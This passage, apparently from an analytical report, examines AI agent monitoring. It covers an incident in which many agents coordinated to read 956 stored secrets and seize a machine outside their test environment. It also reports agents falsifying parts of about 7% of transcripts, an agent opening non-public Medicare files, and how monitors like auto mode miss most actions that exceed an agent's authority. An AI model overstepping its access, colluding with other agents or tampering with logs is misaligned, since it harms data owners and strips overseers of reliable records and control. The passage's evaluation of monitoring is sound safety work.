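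Another five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a machine outside their test environment. Laboratory measures of detection delay end at the alert, so they don't include the delay in responding.

### Would a monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim is plausible, but it was made with hindsight. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, but it doesn't report how often the improved version would raise false alarms on other tests.

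The size of the attack would have made detection easier. If 30,000 agents were running (METR mentions only "tens of thousands"), a monitor with a recall of 10% per agent and an FPR of 0.1% would have flagged about 70 of the 700 attackers, along with 29 harmless agents. Catching one attacker might have been enough to expose the rest. The same monitor would have missed an attack by a single agent nine times out of ten.

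An alerting system would have had to alert people quickly, because over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack soon joined in, according to the web version of METR's report, Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

A monitor also depends on accurate records, and the accounts seem to differ on whether agents tampered with them. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors ultimately see. Both may be right if they mean different logs. METR did not examine OpenAI's investigation or response, so it doesn't settle the question or independently confirm when OpenAI's alerts fired.

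OpenAI's system is now meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June 27 run continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. Under the new rule, responders would pause the run by default after a severe alert of that kind.

This should shorten delays, but each false alarm that staff can't quickly rule out will now interrupt research. OpenAI doesn't publish how many such alerts it receives. If there are many, responders will be under pressure to call them false before the half hour is up.

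In another case that took even longer to surface, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files in Australia on June 18, 2026, and OpenAI didn't learn of it until August, at least 44 days later. The dates alone don't show whether a monitor missed the access or someone overlooked an alert, and these failures would need different fixes.

### Comparison with laboratory results

Auto mode's FPR of 0.4% looks far better than most of the laboratory results:

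| Monitor | What it scores | FPR | Threats missed | Type of threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | One action | 0.4% | 17% | Real oversteps by an agent |
| Gemma 4 (Gosmar and Dahl) | One message | 11.4% | 16.2% | Synthetic attacks |
| *Agent-Sentry*, all layers | A run of about two actions | 3.6% | 3.2% | Prompt injections |
| *LumiMAS*, combined detector | A whole run | 26.7% | 23.2% | Five kinds of failure |

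Much of the difference could come from the unit over which each rate is measured. If errors were independent, auto mode's rate would reach *LumiMAS*'s 26.7% in sessions of 78 checked actions. In runs of two actions, it would be 0.8%, still well below *Agent-Sentry*'s rate.

The false positive rate (FPR) also depends on which actions count as harmless. Anthropic doesn't specify whether its 10,000 actions include those that skip the judge. If they do, and only one action in five reaches the judge, the FPR among the actions that reach it is 2%.

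The base rate can also distort the measured FPR. Real traffic comes without labels, and Anthropic doesn't describe how it established that the 10,000 actions were harmless. If it assumed they were, and 10 were actually dangerous, about eight of the 40 blocks were correct and the true FPR is closer to 0.3%. A laboratory set doesn't have this problem, because the researchers know which items they made harmful.

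The thresholds also reflect different aims. Solomon and colleagues tuned theirs for F1 on a balanced set. Anthropic accepted more misses in its second stage to interrupt users less.

The type of threat may matter most. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of auto mode in 128 scenarios that varied in how much an action could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). Claude Opus labelled the actions, and people verified the labels.

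These rates are far worse than Anthropic's 17% and 0.4% for the same product. The published percentages imply that 51 of the 115 missed threats never reached the judge, because auto mode allows actions of that kind without a check. Of the actions it did check, the judge still missed 70% of the threats and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.
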